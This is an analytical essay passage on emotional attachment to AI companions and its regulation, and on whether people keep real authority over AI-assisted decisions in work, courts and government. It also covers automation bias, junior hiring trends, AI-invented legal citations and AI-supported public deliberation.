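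In a critical review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*, Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and their colleagues concluded that 12 studies of robots and chatbots had established neither true attachment nor a distinct addiction (Dolan, 2026, *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*). They compared the studies with strict psychological definitions. Under these, attachment means wanting to be near someone, turning to them in distress, drawing the confidence from them to explore the world, and suffering when separated, so fondness or frequent use alone does not qualify. Problematic use requires a loss of control, neglect of other priorities, or carrying on despite real harm.

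The reviewers had to reconstruct their selection of studies because the records of the original literature search did not survive, and they don't claim that the selection is complete. The review covers research up to 2025, so it doesn't include either Reddit study, both of which came out in 2026. But newer posts of the same kind would not change its conclusion much, because a clinician can't diagnose someone from a post.

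By contrast, Treuer and Incze (2026) argue in *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* that psychiatrists should treat heavy chatbot use as a possible behavioural addiction. They worry that in vulnerable people it could reinforce harmful beliefs and, rarely, contribute to psychosis. Their paper is a viewpoint based on emerging clinical observations, so it gives a reason to investigate the risk but doesn't estimate its size.

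The two sides disagree less than the word "addiction" implies. The reviewers accept that people form meaningful bonds with AI, and the teenager who spent 89 hours on screen in a week needs help whether or not her problem has its own diagnosis. A diagnosis matters more for counting cases than for deciding whom to help. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* cites a survey of 1,000 users in which 76% showed light to moderate dependence. With a share that high, the questionnaire was probably measuring something closer to habit, and a health service that planned treatment around that number would waste a lot of money.

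### When a companion changes

Companies can alter or withdraw an AI companion at any time, and users' reactions are some of the best evidence of how much it meant to them. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* reports that users on Reddit expressed grief, anger and distress when Replika removed erotic role play. 24tv.ua's *ШІ-чатботи можуть стати емоційно близькими, але це має ризики* reports that some ChatGPT users felt they had lost someone to talk to when OpenAI moved from GPT-4o to a newer model. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes another study in which some users grieved after an update to their companion's personality.

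Some users left or cut back when their AI companion changed or failed. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, a systematic review, describes a Norwegian study that followed 25 Replika users. Updates and technical faults destroyed some people's trust and led them to end the relationship. In the study of teenagers, 5.4% of posts were by people who used Character.AI less because it had become too censored or less engaging. Other users tried to keep what they had. A few teenagers looked for the same thing in other apps and found that it didn't help. Some of Claude's most attached users kept "memory files", with anniversaries and a shared history, so that they could restore the same partner in each new conversation.

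Distress at separation is one of the four signs of attachment, but it also resembles drug withdrawal, and it could be ordinary disappointment, such as people feel when a favourite café closes. The reports of distress come largely from forums, where the most upset users are the most likely to post. Still, they show that some people had come to depend on a product that a company could change without asking them. Human friends can also change or leave, but a company's decision can affect thousands of users in the same week.

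Companies can also make it harder for users to leave. Character.AI's account-deletion page warned users that they would lose "the love that we shared", along with their chats and memories. Shen and colleagues criticise such wording because it makes closing an account feel like abandoning someone.

### Rules for companions

California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, requires companion apps to disclose that they are AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. Operators must remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break and that the companion isn't human. China also regulates humanlike AI services. Draft rules its internet regulator published in December 2025 called for a reminder to all users after two hours of continuous use, and for companies to step in when someone showed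 signs of dependence.

None of the studies discussed here tests whether these rules work. Shen supports reminders that a chatbot isn't human, because she thinks some users don't realise it. But many people who grieved for an AI companion knew it was software, so they would learn nothing from a reminder. A teenager who spends 15 hours a day on an app would get about five reminders under the Californian rule, and could dismiss each one in a second.

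Intervening when someone shows signs of dependence could do more, but the company would first have to recognise dependence, which researchers can't yet define consistently. It would also have to discourage some of its most devoted customers. Cutting them off abruptly could cause the same grief as withdrawing a model. The teenagers' posts suggest a gentler approach, since 5.7% described using Character.AI less after they made friends, started a relationship or returned to other things offline.

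Researchers could test California's rule by comparing minors there with minors in states without such a law, before and after January 2026. They would need to record sleep and time with friends as well as time on the app. If a teenager moved to an unregulated app, the first company's figures would show a drop in use, which would make the rule look successful.

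## Do people keep real authority at work, in courts and in government?

A court can't simply replace a judge with a chatbot, the way someone might replace a friend, because the law usually requires a person to decide. The risk in such jobs is that the person keeps the post while an AI system in effect makes the decisions.

In "Formal and Real Authority in Organizations" (1997), the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. A manager who knows far less about a project than her subordinate will usually approve whatever he recommends, so he has most of the real authority even though she has the formal authority. If an AI system takes over his work and she goes on approving everything, the system's output determines what happens.

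Delegating is often sensible, and a manager who delegates can still look into a project herself when something seems wrong. She has lost her authority only if she lacks the time, information or freedom to decide differently. If she could have checked the AI's answer and didn't bother, she has misused the tool but still has her authority.

### When review becomes a formality

Suppose a benefits officer has 400 minutes a day to review an AI system's recommendations. Approving one takes 3 minutes, and overruling one takes 23 because she has to read the whole file and write a justification. The AI is wrong in a tenth of cases, and she spots every error at a glance.

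| Cases a day | AI errors | Minutes left if she approves everything | Errors she has time to correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 8 | 160 | 8 |
| 100 | 10 | 100 | 5 |
| 120 | 12 | 40 | 2 |
| 133 | 13 | 1 | 0 |

If a manager raises a reviewer's caseload from 80 to 120, the reviewer loses most of her authority while her job description stays the same. Her over-reliance rate rises from zero to 83%, although her judgement is as good as before. Training her to spot errors would not help, because she already spots them all.

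She may also have reasons not to use the time she has. She would be easier to blame for wrongly overruling the AI, because her name is on the justification, than for approving a wrong recommendation as her colleagues do.

Clerks in Polish job centres seem to have lost real authority to software that, from 2014, sorted unemployed people into three groups that determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the software's choice, but they did so in only 0.58% of cases, according to a 2019 report by the research group AlgorithmWatch. The report attributed this to a lack of time, fear of repercussions from supervisors and a belief that the software was objective. The first two are signs of lost authority. The low rate alone wouldn't prove that review was a formality, since a very accurate system would rarely need correcting. Poland abandoned the system in 2019.

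An officer who can't change the outcome may still take the blame for it. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, Elish argues, the nearest human can absorb the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and pilots with little practice flying by hand at high altitude stalled the aircraft. They made serious errors, but the airline and the manufacturer had set up the situation that Bainbridge warned about.

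People can use this idea to excuse too much, though. Someone who had the time and means to check an AI's answer is responsible for it. The officer with 120 cases a day is in a moral crumple zone, but if she had 80 and approved everything so she could go home early, she would deserve the blame.

### Fewer posts for beginners

Employment figures can't show whether workers still make decisions, but they matter here because today's junior workers are the people who would later have to overrule AI.

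In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found no widespread job losses in American payroll records covering between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month. But by June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of their peers in less exposed occupations. The gap had been 15% a year earlier. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

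The 19% is the gap between young people's employment in the more exposed occupations and what it would have been if it had grown as it did in the others. Since November 2022, employment of this age group had fallen by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and risen by about 10% in the others. For every 100 young workers in exposed jobs at the start, there were therefore about 89 at the end instead of 110. Most of the gap came from firms hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing them, so the 19% is not the share who lost their jobs.

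Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no evidence that AI had raised unemployment among recent graduates. They used a US government survey to study graduates aged 22 to 25 in June, July and August 2026, when new graduates look for work. Unemployment did not spike compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but weren't actively looking made the rate nearly two percentage points higher, but that broader rate did not increase significantly in 2026 either.

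Both results can be true, because a graduate who hoped to become a programmer and now manages a shop isn't counted in the exposed occupation but isn't unemployed either. Fairlie and Wu also compared 2026 with the previous four years, so a gradual decline since 2022 would stand out less.

It is less clear that AI caused the 19% gap. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, attribute much of the fall in junior hiring to remote work, which makes beginners harder to supervise and slows their learning, so a firm gains less by hiring them. The jobs that people can do from home are also largely the jobs exposed to AI (the two rankings of occupations have a correlation of 0.77). The researchers used records of 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from four countries. When analysed separately, high exposure to AI and high exposure to remote work each predicted a fall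 of about five percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When the researchers included both, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and often could not be distinguished from zero.

The timing of the decline in junior hiring also gives some support to remote work as an explanation. Harvard economist David Deming points out in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) that the decline started about six months before ChatGPT's release. Fairlie and Wu found some evidence linking graduate unemployment in 2026 to the availability of remote work.

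Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap they found remains after they control for remote work, partly with Lambert and Schindler's own data. They also found that employment fell mainly in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, and was flat or rising where AI mainly assists workers. Remote work doesn't obviously explain that pattern. *You're (not) Hired*, a US Census Bureau working paper, reports that employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell 12% over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release in the combinations of industry and state most exposed to AI.

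But Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI is the cause. The gap shrinks when they account for education, part of it predates ChatGPT, and it is larger in their payroll sample than in national surveys. In a summary of the update, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), they add that estimates that account for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to how they set up the analysis. Remote work probably explains a good part of the earlier decline. It is a less natural explanation for the widening since mid-2025, but Lambert and Schindler's data mostly can't address that period because they end in 2025.

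How firms can keep producing experts depends on the cause. If remote work is to blame, firms can bring beginners into the office more often and get better at supervising them remotely. If AI does the work that beginners learn from, firms would have to pay people to practise.

Either way, a shortage would take a long time to appear. Suppose it takes ten years to train an expert, who then works for another 25. If a profession cuts its intake by 20% today, it will have as many experts as before for ten years. It will have 8% fewer after 20 years and 20% fewer after 35. A firm that waited for the shortage before hiring more beginners would need another ten years to train them.

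Managers seem to want people who can review AI's work, but they don't seem to want to train them. Rost and Stephany (2026), in *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, surveyed 1,435 German firms. Among those that needed entry-level staff, 31.3% expected AI to reduce such hiring over the next two years and 5.5% expected it to increase, while most expected no effect. For experienced staff, 24.9% expected a reduction and 10.1% an increase. Yet when managers considered having AI do simple, standardised tasks, they rated how important it was for a human to review the results at 4.3 out of 5.

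The survey also included an experiment in which some managers read about simple tasks, such as data maintenance, and others read about tasks that required judgement, such as handling complex customer enquiries. The second group was less willing to use AI in place of a new junior, by about half a point on a five-point scale. So firms may keep hiring beginners but give them harder work from the start. That would preserve the supply of experts only if people can learn the harder work without doing the simple work first, which the survey didn't test. A profession might also need fewer experts if AI improves enough.

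### Invented cases in court

Courts provide the best public record of AI errors in professional work. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a database of court decisions about AI-invented material, usually citations of cases that don't exist. It contained 116 cases in May 2025, according to the software developer Willison (2025). Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reports that there were 712 by December, and that judges were complaining that the problem distracted them from the merits of disputes. The legal software company Vaquill (2026) reports 2,184 cases as of 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States.

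The database therefore grew by about 80 cases a month in 2025 and more than 150 a month in 2026. Some of that growth may come from better detection or from Charlotin finding older decisions. Nobody knows how many filings used AI without a problem or how many invented citations went unnoticed, so an error rate can't be calculated from the count.

Judges have responded by imposing fines, referring lawyers to professional regulators and refusing to consider the argument. Charlotin records a British immigration case in which a lawyer cited one invented decision and misrepresented four others, and the tribunal referred the lawyer to the regulator. Charlotin also notes that a Canadian tribunal declined to consider a "British Columbia Fraudulent Transactions Act" cited by a lawyer after finding that it did not exist.

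Punishing lawyers hasn't stopped others from making the same mistake. Willison expected the first famous case, in 2023, to deter them, but Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, notes that the problem has persisted despite court orders, ethics opinions and training courses. Lawyers who use specialist tools still need to check the output. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a study in which legal research systems that look up real documents still produced false material 17% to 33% of the time. It also mentions a recent change to court rules that requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist.

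Most of these cases are ordinary misuse. A lawyer can usually check whether a case exists in a few minutes, and nothing forces her to file a brief before checking. She isn't in a moral crumple zone, because she had control and didn't use it. Courts are also unusually good at catching this kind of error, since the other side has a strong incentive to look for it.

Errors that reach a judge's own decision are more serious. In July 2025 Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, withdrew an opinion that misdescribed rulings and contained invented quotations. Gultekin-Várkonyi (2026), in *Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems?*, credits the judge with detecting the errors, but a lawyer in the case had pointed them out in a letter. Neals later told the US Senate that an intern had used ChatGPT. Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, replaced a faulty order the same month and said a law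 clerk had used Perplexity, another AI tool. Both judges said the drafts had gone out before the usual review. That review would probably have caught the errors, so these cases too look like misuse.

A divorce case in Georgia is closer to a loss of authority. The trial judge signed an order that relied on two cases that don't exist. The husband's lawyer had apparently drafted the order, which is common practice in American courts. The judge could have looked up the cases but seems not to have done so, and in effect let one side write the decision. The wife appealed, and in June 2025 the Georgia Court of Appeals threw out the order and fined the lawyer $2,500. Appeal courts exist partly to correct such mistakes, but someone who couldn't afford an appeal would have been stuck with the order.

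AI could also influence judges in ways that a list of invented cases wouldn't reveal. Gultekin-Várkonyi describes tools that summarise case materials and draft reasoning for courts. A summary could omit one side's best argument even if every case it cites is real. The losing party might notice that the judgment ignores her argument, but she wouldn't know why. Gultekin-Várkonyi concludes that the legal profession should use generative AI only with strong restraint. That seems right for tools that summarise evidence for a judge, but too strict for a lawyer who uses AI to find cases and then reads them.

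### Officials, consultants and a virtual minister

Government decisions often have no opposing party to check the sources. The Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to give childcare benefit claims a risk score, and officials reviewed the highest-scoring claims by hand. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the officials got no information about why a claim had scored highly. Without knowing the reason for a suspicion, they couldn't easily dismiss it. The authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. The model was only one cause, because officials had also applied very harsh rules. But the manual review gave parents little protection, because officials kept the role of reviewer without the information they needed to decide.

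More recent cases involve chatbots and look more like the lawyers' mistakes. In October 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee of about A$440,000 for a report to the Australian government on a computer system that penalises welfare claimants. A university researcher had found references to publications that don't exist and an invented quotation from a court judgment. The government department said the corrections didn't affect the recommendations. If so, officials had kept control of the substance, but invented sources make it hard to know what the recommendations were based on.

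In autumn 2025 a safety committee in Birmingham, England, barred supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match, on the advice of West Midlands Police. The police evidence mentioned an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham that never took place. The chief constable first denied that the force had used AI, then told Parliament in January 2026 that the false match had come from Microsoft's Copilot. Anyone could have checked the fixture list, so this was misuse. The police evidence had other faults, so the committee might have made the same decision without the false match. Parliament and the press exposed the error, but only after the supporters had missed the game.

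Albania has gone furthest in giving AI a title. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama presented an AI called Diella as a minister responsible for public contracts. Diella, which appears as an animated woman, had previously helped people use a government website. Rama said the move would make tenders free of corruption. However, the presidential decree made him responsible for creating and running the virtual minister, so formal authority stayed with him.

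Who has real authority over contracts handled by Diella, Albania's AI minister, depends on who sets the criteria, who enters the bids and who can change the result. If Diella's output decided the winner and no official could alter it, software would have authority over public money. But officials would keep that authority if they wrote the criteria to suit a favoured company, and they could use Diella as an excuse. This second possibility is plausible, because in December 2025 prosecutors placed the head of the state agency that developed Diella under house arrest in an investigation into alleged tender-rigging. The government has published too little about how Diella works to show that it decides anything, so its title of minister is not evidence that people have lost power.

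### What the law asks of overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems. These include many systems that employers use to select staff, authorities use to assess benefit claims, and judges use to research and interpret the law. The requirement generally would not cover a chatbot that a lawyer uses to write a brief.

Companies that supply such systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, ignore or reverse that output, and stop the system. Suppliers must also enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 adds that the organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them.

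These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

The requirement to be aware of automation bias is probably the weakest part. The benefits officer with 120 cases a day could know everything about automation bias and still have time to correct only two errors. The physicians who did worse with flawed AI suggestions had all taken a 20-hour course on AI. In a 2025 paper on automation bias in the AI Act, the legal scholars Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier argue that the law concentrates on suppliers, although both a system's design and the conditions in which people use it cause the bias. They also doubt that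 a regulator could enforce a duty of awareness.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies ask of them. Requiring oversight can then do harm by making a faulty system seem acceptable and shifting responsibility to the person overseeing it. Green proposes requiring agencies to show, before they adopt an algorithm, that it is suitable for the decision and that the planned oversight works.

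His conclusion may be too pessimistic about oversight in general, since payment and immediate feedback helped people reject wrong answers in the puzzle experiments. But his proposal doesn't depend on that pessimism. An agency could test its reviewers with planted errors before the system goes live, as long as it gives them the caseload they will actually have.

EU law also restricts important decisions based solely on automated processing, under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's score can itself count as such a decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. A bank therefore can't avoid the rule just by having an employee sign the refusal. The court didn't specify how much independent thought the employee must give the decision, and a claimant would have to find out how the employee reached it.

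### Using AI to hear more people

AI might also increase people's authority. Most citizens have little say between elections, partly because careful public discussion is expensive. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, note that citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people study an issue and make recommendations, typically have only 50 to 200 members. A public consultation can attract thousands of comments, but few people respond to one another, and officials struggle to extract anything useful.

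Enríquez and colleagues propose using AI to ask people a few questions that make them reflect before they comment, to summarise and group thousands of contributions, and to help moderators keep the discussion civil. AI could also translate between languages and help people put their views into words. Adding each extra participant would then cost little compared with hiring trained facilitators.

There is some experimental evidence that AI can help groups find common ground on political questions. In a study published in *Science* in 2024, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues asked small groups in Britain to write down their views on a political question. An AI system drafted statements that the whole group might accept, and the members ranked the drafts, criticised the winner and received a revised version. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the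 time, and groups were less divided afterwards. That is a modest advantage, but an AI mediator that costs almost nothing doesn't have to be much better than a human one to be useful. The study didn't show that any government would act on the statements.

The greatest risk is in AI summaries of public comments. Suppose 10,000 people comment on a plan to close a bus route, and 100 of them explain that the route is the only way to reach a dialysis clinic. A summary of the ten most common points could easily omit this because only 1% of commenters mentioned it. If officials read only the summary, the AI's selection determines what they learn from the comments. Enríquez and colleagues warn that language models' summaries often underrepresent minority views.

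They propose that AI in public discussion should preserve people's ability to choose for themselves, encourage mutual respect, give everyone an equal chance to be heard, and support active citizenship without replacing it. They would also keep language models separate from formal democratic decisions. Separating discussion from decisions helps only if officials can look beyond the AI's account of the discussion. A council could link every point in a summary to the original comments, ask participants whether it represented them fairly, and have officials read a random sample themselves. In a sample of 300 comments, about three would mention the clinic, and there would be about a 5% chance that none did.
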